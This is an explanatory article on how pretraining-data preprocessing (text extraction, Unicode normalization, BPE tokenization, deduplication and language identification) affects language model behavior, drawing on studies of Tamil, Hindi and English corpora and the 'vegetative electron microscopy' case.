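# How Pretraining Data Preprocessing Shapes Language Model Behavior

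## From web page to training token

Developers build a large language model, a kind of neural network, mainly by pretraining it on a very large body of text, the corpus. During pretraining, the network learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, and developers use hardly any of it unchanged. Preprocessing is everything they do to collected text before training. They extract the words from web pages, standardize the characters, sort documents by language, remove text that looks bad or duplicated, and split the rest into tokens, the units the model processes. Each step affects what the finished model can learn and write, and developers usually settle these steps long before they have a model to test.

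### Prediction, tokens and embeddings

At every position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to each possible next unit. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the unit that follows. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all". If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82; at 0.08, the loss is 2.53. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, over trillions of positions in a large run. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad, so if the corpus contains a cookie notice, the model is trained to predict it like any other text.

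Language models predict text in units called tokens. A token is often a whole word if the word is common and a fragment if it is rare. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, argue against using whole words because the number of distinct words keeps growing as a corpus grows, and because Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark words with spaces. Single characters are easier to define but are very small units. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage devised BPE to compress data, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it for machine translation, according to the short history in *LLBPE* (2026).

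BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* takes a toy corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The first four merges are these:

| Merge | Pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
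| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The pair p + u started with a count of 17, ahead of u + n, but fell to 12 after the first merge combined the "u" in "pug" with the "g". To tokenize new text, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order it learned them, so "bug" becomes b and ug, and "unhug" becomes un and hug. Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of merges, for vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Many start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so they can encode any input.

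The vocabulary depends entirely on the counts. Suppose a filter removed every document containing "hug" or "hugs" before tokenizer training. The first merge would then be p + u, the token "ug" would never form, and a byte-based tokenizer would split "hug" into three separate letters. *TREX* (2026) cites an estimate by Lesci and colleagues that including or excluding one subword can change the probability a model gives to that string by a factor of up to 17.

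For each token in the vocabulary, the model also learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Embeddings are weights, and training adjusts them along with the model's other weights. If a token hardly ever occurs in the corpus, the model has very little data for learning its embedding.

### One page through the pipeline

Most open pretraining corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Imagine that one of these pages is a recipe for cawl, a Welsh lamb stew, on a small cooking site. The page has a menu, a cookie notice, an introduction in English with a few lines of Welsh, a list of ingredients that calls for 1½ kg of lamb, numbered steps and some readers' comments. Two other sites have copied it.

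The first step is extraction, in which a program finds the main text of a page, such as a recipe, in its HTML and discards the rest. A lenient extractor keeps the navigation menu, and a strict one may lose the ingredients or the comments. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text as well as raw pages, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, avoided the ready-made text because it contains menus and boilerplate.

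Normalization then rewrites characters into a standard form. NFKC, one of several forms defined by Unicode, replaces special characters with plainer equivalents. It turns "1½" into "11⁄2", so one and a half looks like eleven halves. Some normalization happens later, inside the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows a tokenizer for BERT, an older language model, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?".

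Next, language identification (LID) gives the document a label and a confidence score. An English pipeline would probably keep the recipe, including the Welsh lines, without labelling them as Welsh. If the cook had written mostly in Welsh, it would have dropped the page. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier has no label for a language, text in that language is either lost or labelled as another language. FineWeb2 is an open corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages.

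Filtering removes documents that look poor or unsafe. Simple rules flag pages with many repeated words or with few lines that end in punctuation, as in an ingredient list. A quality classifier may then compare the page with a set of good examples, and a blocklist may remove the page for one word in the comments. Deduplication keeps one of the three versions of the recipe, not necessarily the original. It may also cut passages that recur across many pages, such as the cookie notice. Tokenization comes last. "Cawl" is rare in English text, so it will probably be split into several tokens. If the tokenizer collapses white space, the numbered steps run together into one line.

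The amounts removed are very large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the count after each step for its web text:

| Step | Documents left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
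| Repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |

The developers then scored the remaining documents for quality and drew their final mixture from 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the documents they started with. Many of the discarded documents were copies, so the developers lost a smaller share of the distinct text than of the documents.

*FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. The order of the steps varies, however. Deduplication usually comes last, as it does in the Turkish pipeline, because it needs a lot of computing and filters have shrunk the corpus by then. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering so that they could test each filter on text already free of copies and see its effect on the final corpus directly. The Somali pipeline in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) starts by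 removing exact copies, which made up 13.8% of its documents. Some pipelines also omit steps. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five pipelines and reports that all of them deduplicate, but that the one for C4, a widely used English corpus, has no step that isolates the main body of a page.

### Four routes from a choice to a behavior

Developers often run a toxicity classifier over the corpus and remove the text it flags. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on the remaining text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognizing toxicity.

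A tokenizer can also alter text before it reaches the model. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe two models they built for Tamil. The first model's tokenizer collapsed every run of white space into a single space, so the model never saw a line break and could not represent lists, verse or indented code. When they tested that tokenizer on 320 multi-line samples of code and 204 of verse, it reproduced none of them exactly.

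A model trains on every copy of a repeated text, so a legal notice that appears on a million pages counts a million times in the loss. The model can learn to reproduce the notice while learning little else from those tokens. Some repetition is deliberate. Kumaresan and colleagues had 13.9 billion tokens of native Tamil text and wanted about 29 billion Tamil tokens for training, so they used their best sources up to four times.

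Finally, the vocabulary may not match the text. Kumaresan and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model from Alibaba, uses an average of 1.35 tokens for an English word and 9.44 for a Tamil one. Their own tokenizer uses 1.55 for Tamil. A model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once, so Tamil text reaches Qwen2.5's limit in about one-seventh as many words as English text. Kumaresan and colleagues suspect the cause is a rule that splits words at any character that is not a letter, since Unicode classes Tamil vowel signs as combining marks rather than letters, but they did not measure how much of the gap the rule explains. The vocabulary can also contain tokens that rarely appear in the corpus, which is one source of glitch tokens.

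A single preprocessing choice can affect the model in more than one of these ways. A filter that discards most Tamil pages leaves the model with little Tamil to learn from. If developers also fit the tokenizer to the filtered corpus, it splits the remaining Tamil into more tokens.

### Why the choices get little scrutiny

The computational linguists Kyle Gorman and Yuval Pinter have remarked that preprocessing is treated as a dark art. This is partly because preprocessing happens before training, and mistakes are expensive to fix afterward. Repairing a filter or a tokenizer doesn't change an existing model, whose weights reflect the old text, so the sure remedy is to pretrain again. Pretraining the base model took over 90% of the computing used for *Olmo 3*. Kumaresan and colleagues pretrained their model again because of the lost line breaks and several other faults. The new run cost them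 about $4,765, for a model that is very small by current standards.

Developers test their preprocessing choices mostly on small models and mostly by an average score across many benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 benchmark tasks in nine languages and kept 84, discarding those whose scores were noisy, stayed near chance or did not rise steadily during training. They then averaged the remaining scores for each language. *Olmo 3* likewise dropped noisy tasks from its averages. Averaging is a sensible way to choose the better corpus overall but a poor way to detect a narrow fault. In a plain average over 43 tasks, the size of the *Olmo 3* suite, a 20-point drop on one task lowers the score by less than half a point. If no task involves laying out verse, a model's inability to produce line breaks doesn't lower its score at all.

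Checks on a single step can also mislead. In one of Kumaresan and colleagues' filters for scanned books, a rule seemed safe because they had measured only how rarely it rejected clean text. Two people later read 41 passages that the rule had rejected and found that 37 were usable Tamil. The rule accounted for about half of the filter's rejections.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose a model mangles fractions, and someone suspects NFKC. A report of the failure is an anecdote, which shows that the behavior exists and is worth investigating but doesn't identify the cause. If several models whose developers used NFKC did worse on fractions than several others, that would be a correlation. A correlation is stronger evidence, but the models will also differ in size, data sources, filters and later training, any of which could explain the gap.

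The strongest evidence of a step's effect comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes only that step and compares the resulting models. Penedo and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same architecture, size, tokenizer and number of training tokens. One model in each pair learned from text that had gone through the step, and the other from text that had not. By testing nine languages separately, they found that deduplication generally helped, but by amounts that varied widely between languages for no reason they could identify. Developers use similar designs to judge new data sources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small trial runs in which half the data comes from the previous large run's mixture and half from the source under test.

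Many repairs fall short of this standard. A volunteer on the Tamil project traced the first model's rambling replies to training documents that had been joined without separators. The explanation is plausible, and the team changed the procedure, but they also changed the tokenizer, the data mixture and much else at the same time. They say they cannot attribute later results to any one fix. Other claims need no ablation. If a tokenizer removes all line breaks from its input, inspecting the tokenizer is enough to establish that the model never received one.

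An ablation can itself give the wrong answer, because developers can rarely afford to run it at full scale. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained models of 125 million parameters on DCLM, an open web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. They used two similar learning rates, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the lower rate the original corpus gave the better model, and at the slightly higher rate the stricter version did. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on test text by roughly

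−η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

where each g is the gradient of a loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term rewards training text that pushes the model the same way the test text would. The second grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can overturn a ranking that the first term had set. Wang and colleagues recommend very small learning rates for such trials. Across 23 ways of preparing a corpus, this brought the ranking from small models into close agreement with that from models of a billion parameters, each tuned to its own corpus (a rank correlation above 0.95).

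Those rankings are based on overall loss. Finding out whether NFKC hurts a model's handling of fractions requires training models with and without it, preferably with several random seeds and more than one learning rate, and then testing them on fractions.

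## Extracting text and normalizing characters

Filtering and every other step after extraction work only on the text that the extractor keeps, so a table it drops never reaches the model.

### What extractors drop

Most large open corpora use a single extractor for every page. DCLM used resiliparse, FineWeb used trafilatura, and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC used jusText. jusText splits a page into blocks and classes each as content or boilerplate by its length, its share of linked text and its number of very common words ("the", "of"). Tables of figures and blocks of code contain few such words, so jusText often discards them. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs, and it can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and text patterns, and DCLM preferred it for its speed.

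In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three programs on the same Common Crawl pages, applied the same filters and deduplication to each output, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. For tables and code, they first selected pages likely to contain real tables or real code, then extracted those pages with each program and mixed the output into the training text.

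| Extractor | Tokens left after filtering | Standard benchmarks | Questions about tables | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

The choice of extractor hardly affects scores on standard benchmarks. When Li and colleagues trained smaller models three times each, the average score was 28.3 with resiliparse and 28.6 with trafilatura, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0, so the gaps in the benchmark column are probably noise. Results like these led developers to treat extractors as interchangeable. Comparing an extractor's output with what a person would extract doesn't show which extractor produces better models either. Trafilatura scored well above jusText in one such comparison, but the Nemotron-CC developers found that the two produced similar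 models.

The choice of extractor does, however, change which pages survive the pipeline. Only 39% of the pages that survived under at least one extractor survived under more than one. The quality classifier scores the extracted text and keeps roughly the top 11% of pages, so a leftover menu or a missing list can presumably change whether a page passes. Part of the difference is chance, since deduplication may keep one of two near copies in one version of the corpus and the other in the next. But when Li and colleagues pooled the pages from all three extractors and deduplicated again, they lost only 7–8% of the tokens.

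The pool held up to 71% more text than the resiliparse corpus alone, or 58% more after the second deduplication. Models trained on the largest pool matched the resiliparse model on the main benchmark average but scored about two points lower on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Pooling helped most when Li and colleagues cut the supply of raw pages so far that models had to train on the same text many times. Text is ordinarily that scarce for most languages other than English, but they tested only English.

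The choice of extractor matters a great deal for tables. jusText generally removes them. Trafilatura rewrites them in Markdown, a plain-text markup, but can lose the contents of cells, and resiliparse separates cells with white space but sometimes runs columns together. Li and colleagues trained models on 80% general text and 20% table pages, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. Adding the jusText version of the table pages made almost no difference compared with a model that saw no extra table pages and scored 1.1 after twice as much training. The resiliparse model did best in all seven table formats tested, including Markdown, so a mismatch between training and test formats alone is unlikely to explain why the trafilatura model did worse. Li and colleagues could not determine whether missing cells or something else was the cause.

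Developers can partly repair this damage late in training. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model roughly matches Meta's Llama 3 8B on standard tests, but it scored 5.0 on the table questions, against Llama's 29.3. Li and colleagues redid only the last phase of its training, adding pages with tables to the data. Its table score rose to 22.7, while its score on the standard benchmarks fell by about two points. Blending the new weights with the original ones recovered most of that loss.

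For code, Li and colleagues took a model already trained on 2 trillion tokens and trained it on a final 200 billion, a quarter of them from web pages with code and at least a quarter from ordinary source files. The model scored 21.4 when the web pages were extracted with jusText, lower than the 22.5 it scored when general web text replaced those pages. Trafilatura keeps some code but collapses line breaks and strips indentation, and Li and colleagues suggest that better handling of white space may explain resiliparse's one-point lead. Their Python results don't fit that explanation, because the trafilatura model scored higher even though indentation is part of Python's grammar. It scored 28.0 against 26.7 in this experiment, and 23.2 against 20.5 when they trained models from scratch. The correctly indented source files in the mix may have been enough for the model to learn the layout. Li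 and colleagues also lacked the computing power to measure how much scores vary between runs at this size, so a gap of a point or two may be due to chance.

Extraction can also corrupt formulas. An author can write 10⁵ in HTML by putting the 5 between superscript tags, and an extractor that strips the tags but keeps the characters outputs 105. Nemotron-CC-Math, a corpus of mathematical web pages, took the addresses listed in earlier mathematical corpora and extracted the pages again, using the text-only browser lynx and a language model, Phi-4. It found that many of the pages also contained code, and that models trained on its version of that code were better at coding.

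### Scans, fonts and columns

A PDF typically records each character's position on the page, which may not match the reading order. A scanned book contains only images of its pages, so developers must run optical character recognition (OCR) to get text from it. Kumaresan and colleagues, who built the Tamil models, needed books because they had little besides web text. In one collection of 8,053 PDFs, 5,006 held only page images or an empty text layer. Other files had text in the wrong form. One 225-page textbook of spoken Tamil yielded 320,902 characters, none of them Tamil letters, because the file stored its Tamil in Latin letters or in an obsolete font encoding.

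Gibberish from OCR is fairly easy to find. Kumaresan and colleagues gave each document a garble score,

g = unknown words + short fragments + 2 × impossible spellings

where each term is a share of the document's Tamil words and "unknown" means absent from a vocabulary drawn from clean web pages. They then read 20 documents that the score had flagged and 20 that it had not. Of the flagged ones, 12 were garbled. Among ten OCR documents that had passed, three were two-column pages on which the software had interleaved the lines of the two columns. Every word on such a page may be correct, so a score computed from single words cannot detect the fault. It also misses OCR errors that turn one real word into another. In the other direction, it flagged 29% of a collection of classical texts that read perfectly well but use old words. The team stopped applying it to the classics and wrote a separate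 rule to remove interleaved pages from one of their book collections.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Interleaved columns are also one of two proposed origins for "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense phrase that has spread through scientific papers and language models. It resembles the name of a standard laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, counted nearly two dozen articles containing the phrase or a close variant. A Russian chemist had noticed it in 2022, in a paper that Springer Nature later retracted.

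Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. He speculated that software had read straight across the columns, that an AI model had absorbed the result, and that fraudulent authors had then copied the model's text. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies two papers from the 1950s in which text was misread this way, both in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also describes an unrelated error in Persian, where the words for "scanning" (روبشی) and "vegetative" (رویشی) differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

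The evidence for the column error is the printed page, where the words appear side by side. However, nothing connects that page to the later papers, and the dates are evidence against Magazinov's full account, because the papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce the phrase.

A translation error would explain why most of the affected articles have authors from Iran, but a misread American journal would not. In the comments on Language Hat's *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on a language blog, one reader observed that many of the papers print the abbreviation SEM right beside "vegetative electron microscope". Their authors evidently meant "scanning". A blog comment is a weak source, but anyone can check this one against the papers. The case remains circumstantial without a Persian draft to compare with its English translation, but a translation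 error is the better-supported origin of the phrase in these papers.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", and the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. That inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so GPT-2 might have failed to produce the phrase even if its corpus contained it. A misread scan and a mistranslated abstract would also add the same three words to the corpus, and a completion test can't show which one did, so the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that an extraction fault changed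 a model.

### One letter, two encodings

Text that an extractor has recovered correctly can still differ in ways no reader would see. Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, and the encoding UTF-8 turns each code point into one to four bytes. For many accented letters Unicode offers two routes:

| What the reader sees | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| é | U+00E9 (é) | C3 A9 |
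| é | U+0065 (e), U+0301 (combining acute accent) | 65 CC 81 |

Ordinary string comparison treats the two Unicode spellings of "café" as different text. A byte-level tokenizer may therefore split the word differently depending on the keyboard or program that produced it. BPE also counts the two spellings separately when choosing merges.

Normalization removes the difference by rewriting both to the same code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the procedure. The Vietnamese letter ệ shows all of its steps, starting from text that stores it as ê followed by a separate dot below:

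1. Decompose. The program replaces every composite character with its parts and repeats this until nothing more comes apart. The letter becomes e, circumflex, dot below.
2. Reorder. Each combining mark has a class number, and the program sorts consecutive marks by it. Marks below the letter come before marks above it, which gives e, dot below, circumflex.
3. Recompose, in two of the four forms. The program joins e and the dot into ẹ, then ẹ and the circumflex into the single character ệ.

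The four Unicode normalization forms differ in how much they decompose characters and in whether they recompose them afterward. Canonical decomposition replaces a character only with an equivalent that should always look and behave the same. Compatibility decomposition, marked by a K in the form's name, also replaces characters that look different from their equivalents but stand for the same underlying letter or digit.

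| Form | Decomposition | Recomposes? | é | 10⁵ | ﬁ (one character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no | e + accent | 10⁵ | ﬁ |
| NFC | canonical | yes | é | 10⁵ | ﬁ |
| NFKD | compatibility | no | e + accent | 105 | f + i |
| NFKC | compatibility | yes | é | 105 | f + i |

NFC and NFD should not change how text looks on the screen. They discard the record of which encoding the author used and merge a few duplicate characters, such as the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. NFC leaves plain English unchanged, along with most Western European text that uses single-character accents.

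NFKC and NFKD can change the meaning of text. For example, "10⁵ cells" becomes "105 cells", an error that filters are unlikely to catch because the new text looks normal. Similarly, x² and x₂ both become x2. Some of the changes are useful. The ligature ﬁ, common in text from PDFs, becomes two letters, so "ﬁlter" matches "filter", and the full-width and half-width forms of Japanese characters merge. The Unicode Consortium compares these forms to lowercasing, which helps with matching but may destroy meaning, and warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. Its FAQ, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern. If a safety filter and a model handle look-alike or invisible characters differently, they may process different strings from the same input.

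Developers can also undo normalization by accident when they join pieces of text. The joined text may not be normalized even if each piece is, because an accent at the start of one piece can attach to the last letter of the piece before. A pipeline that normalizes line by line and then joins the lines should check the result again.

### Whether to normalize at all

Gorman and Pinter (2025), in *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, argue that every corpus should have one consistent normalization. Their main experiment uses a Hindi treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with grammatical structure. Some Hindi letters carry a dot that changes the consonant, and the treebank encodes the word for "flood" sometimes with the dot built into the letter and sometimes with the dot as a separate character. Gorman and Pinter trained an existing parser on the original data and again on the data after NFKC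 normalization, with all other settings unchanged. The share of words linked to the right head with the right label rose from 87.09% to 87.38%. Normalization removed about one error in 44, with almost no extra work.

They describe NFKC as joining the dot to its letter, but Unicode excludes these Hindi letters from recomposition, so NFKC and NFC both leave the dot separate. Their argument still holds because it requires only that every copy of the word come out the same, but anyone who checks a pipeline by looking for the single-character version won't find it. Since both forms leave the dot separate, NFC would have merged the two spellings of "flood" just as well, without the risk to superscripts. Gorman and Pinter's advice that any of the four forms will do is too permissive for a general corpus.

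Van der Goot (2026) makes the opposing case in *From Bytes to Subwords*. Different input methods can encode the same character differently, and speakers of different languages use different input methods, so the encoding is a clue to who wrote the text. Van der Goot tested this by classifying text in 2,307 languages, with 1,000 examples of each, using a Naive Bayes classifier that looked only at which sequences of one to five characters occur in a text. Over ten random seeds, accuracy averaged 91.75% on the original text and 91.70% after NFC. It was higher on the original text with every seed, but the average difference was only one document in 2,000.

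Van der Goot also objects that normalization makes a tokenizer lossy. A lossless tokenizer passes a simple test:

decode(encode(text)) = text

A tokenizer that applies NFC fails this test on a decomposed é, because the letter comes back composed. Van der Goot examined the tokenizers of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November 2025. He read each tokenizer's settings, then passed a set of characters sensitive to normalization through it and compared the output with each of the four forms. He found NFC in 242 models and the other forms in 9. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so 242 overstates the number of separate decisions to use NFC. The method also misses models that strip accents, and it cannot detect normalization that developers applied to the corpus before tokenizing it, a step they seldom document.

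Neither experiment is strong evidence of how a large language model would respond. A treebank is small, so merging two spellings of a word gives the parser noticeably more examples of it. A large model sees common words many times in either spelling and can learn that they are interchangeable. The benefit of merging should therefore shrink for common words but persist for rare ones and for languages with little text. Mixed encodings may also harm a language model in a way the parser experiment doesn't measure, because a tokenizer fitted to them may use separate vocabulary entries for both spellings or break the rarer one into fragments.

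The loss that van der Goot measured should matter even less for a language model, which can usually tell the language from the words. His classifier had to choose among 2,307 languages from character sequences alone, so encoding differences caused by the writer's keyboard could decide close cases. Neither paper includes the direct test, an ablation of NFC on a language such as Hindi or Vietnamese, where the encodings vary.

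The two positions can also be combined if a developer runs the language classifier on the original text, keeping whatever signal the encoding holds, and applies NFC afterward. Treating training text and users' text alike matters more. Kumaresan and colleagues applied NFC to the Tamil corpus but built no normalization into the tokenizer, so the tokenizer passes the lossless test. But if a user's phone sends decomposed Tamil vowel signs and no other software normalizes them, the model receives sequences that were very rare in its pretraining data. This is a practical risk, since the team's checks missed decomposed vowel signs in the fine-tuning data, which a volunteer on the project found. The application can normalize its input, or, as van der Goot suggests, developers can normalize only part of the training text so that the model learns both encodings.

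### Stripped accents and missing joiners

Some pipelines go further and delete accents. They usually apply NFD, which separates the marks from their letters, and then remove every character that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark. This turns é into e but leaves the Polish ł and the Danish ø unchanged, because Unicode doesn't treat their strokes as separable.

Gorman and Pinter oppose removing accents in most cases, because accents often distinguish words. In Greek, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". GreekBERT, a Greek language model trained on text without accents, performs poorly at analyzing the forms of Greek words. Gorman and Pinter say the missing accents may be the reason, but no ablation confirms this. Removing accents does make "law" and "county" identical in the input, so the model has to use context to tell them apart.

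Some evidence favors stripping diacritics. Arabic and Hebrew writers leave out most vowel marks except in religious and teaching texts, so marked forms are rare in training data, and tokenizers handle them badly. In Gorman and Pinter's samples, the tokenizer of Meta's original LLaMA used 62 tokens for an Arabic passage with its marks and 28 without them. For a Hebrew passage, it used 98 and 42. For a Spanish sentence, the difference was one token. They also cite a study of BioMistral, a medical model, which defined Romanian terms better when the prompt left out the accents, as Romanians commonly do in everyday writing. These results are a reason to accept text in both forms. They don't require deleting marks that writers included, and a model trained only on unmarked text can't learn to write them.

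Invisible characters are even easier to lose. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner take up no space on the screen, but in several South Asian scripts they control whether neighboring consonants fuse into one shape. Marathi and Sinhala use the joiner, and Malayalam and Telugu the non-joiner, to prevent incorrect fusions. In a 2024 study of transliteration, Kirov and colleagues found that the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, contains neither character, so mT5 has no token for a distinction these languages make in writing. Gorman and Pinter, who discuss the study, presume that an overzealous cleaning step removed the joiners from the training text, but they do not identify the step.

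A cleaning rule that suits one language can damage text in another. Kumaresan and colleagues removed zero-width joiners that follow the pulli, the Tamil mark for a consonant without a vowel. The joiners had kept correctly spelled classical words from matching the vocabulary used to compute the garble score, so those words were counted as damaged. Stripping joiners from every language in a multilingual corpus would remove meaningful characters from Marathi and Sinhala.

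### Lost indentation

White space is just as easy to mistake for noise. The first Tamil model's tokenizer had erased every line break, and Kumaresan and colleagues designed the next tokenizer to reproduce any input exactly. But cleaning scripts process the text before the tokenizer does, and in the first build of the new corpus they collapsed every run of four or more spaces in the English, mathematical and code sources.

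Python programs mark their structure by indentation, usually four spaces for each level. A short function looks like this:

```
def sign(n):
    if n < 0:
        return "minus"
    return "plus"
```

With each run of spaces reduced to one, it becomes:

```
def sign(n):
 if n < 0:
 return "minus"
 return "plus"
```

Python rejects the second version because the line after "if" must be indented further than the "if". Files with only one level of indentation still parse, because Python accepts a single space as an indent. Files indented with tabs also parse, but almost all others fail. Of 500 Python files that the team sampled from the damaged build, 106 parsed. After the team rebuilt the sources with white space intact, 452 parsed, and most of the remaining 48 failed because they used the older Python 2 print statement.

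The build had passed its automatic checks, but a coding agent found the fault when the team had it read the packed documents instead of the build logs. The files were repaired before training began, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done. The Python scores of the trafilatura models suggest that badly indented web pages do little harm if the training data also includes well-formed source code. In the damaged Tamil build the source code itself was broken, which would have left the model few correct examples of nested Python. Running a parser over a few hundred sampled files takes very little compute and tests the text in the form the model will be trained on.

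## Identifying the language of each document

After extraction and normalization, a pipeline labels each document with its language. The label determines whether a page enters an English corpus. In a multilingual corpus, it also determines which filters the page goes through and how often the model trains on it. Most web pages don't come with a language label, so a program has to infer the language from the text.

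### From character sequences to a label

Large neural classifiers are too slow and expensive for billions of pages, as Penedo and colleagues point out, so most pipelines use something much simpler. A common choice is fastText, a small text classifier from Facebook's research lab. It labels a document in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into short overlapping character sequences, called n-grams. With a length of three, "cawl" gives "caw" and "awl", plus sequences that mark the start and end of the word.
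2. It looks up a list of numbers for each n-gram, fixed during its own training, and averages these lists into a single one, h.
3. It multiplies h by a list of weights w for each language it knows and turns the results into probabilities.
4. It outputs the language with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

The probability of language i is

p(i) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

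where the sum runs over every language on the classifier's list. Averaging discards the order of the n-grams, so one that occurs many times can outweigh the rest of the text. The probabilities always add up to 1, so some listed language comes out on top even if the text is a parts catalogue. A high confidence score means that the text fits one listed language much better than the others, which is different from a high chance that the label is right.

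Developers then set a threshold and drop documents that score below it. The multilingual corpora mC4 and CC-100 used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, respectively, for every language. FineWeb, an English corpus, used 0.65, and about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl passed.

### Rare languages and false positives

Suppose 1 document in 100,000 is in the language a developer wants. A classifier correctly labels 95% of those documents (its recall) and wrongly gives the same label to 0.1% of all others (its false-positive rate). Among 10 million documents, 100 are in the target language. The classifier labels 95 of them correctly, but it also gives the label to about 10,000 documents in other languages. Its precision, the share of labelled documents that are in the target language, is 95 out of 10,095, or 0.9%.

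In general, if x is the target language's share of all documents, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = x r / (x r + (1 − x) f)

On a test set where half the documents are in the language, the same classifier has a precision of 99.9%. For English, which makes up 40% of documents, precision would be 99.8%. Precision differs across the three cases only because x differs.

A stricter threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. How much it lowers each depends on the classifier, so the second and third rows below use invented rates to show the trade:

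| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Strictest | 60% | 0.001% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The strictest setting loses 40 of the 100 documents that exist, and most of the resulting corpus is still in the wrong language. The lost documents are also unlikely to be a random sample, because pages with slang, dialect or some English look least like the classifier's training text and are probably removed most often.

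In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) describe a language classifier at Google that covered 224 languages and had a median F1 of 96.8 on held-out test sets. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100.) They ran it on about 100 billion web documents and kept only sentences whose label matched that of the whole document. They then asked fluent speakers of 17 less common languages, or of close relatives, to check samples. The median precision was 5.5%. Precision was 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script, and 1% for Zhuang. Cherokee also has its own script but reached only 16%, because people use Cherokee letters to decorate English text.

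Many of the errors come from counting n-grams. About half of the sentences labelled as Oromo, an East African language, were English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times; "essa" is among the five most common four-letter sequences in Oromo. Other labels were applied to particular kinds of junk. For example, badly decoded PDFs made up 91% of the text labelled as Varhadi, a language of India.

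Caswell and colleagues tested several ways to raise precision. Keeping only sentences in which at least 20% of the words appear in a list of known words raised median precision to 52.5%. Filtering with a larger neural classifier raised it to 71.2%. The best method varied by language. Requiring at least one distinctively Oromo word raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 80%, while the neural classifier raised it to 33%. For Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, the word test left precision at 4%, and the neural classifier raised it to 83%. Median recall stayed above 90% for all three methods, but Caswell and colleagues measured it on clean test sentences, so recall on real web text may have been lower.

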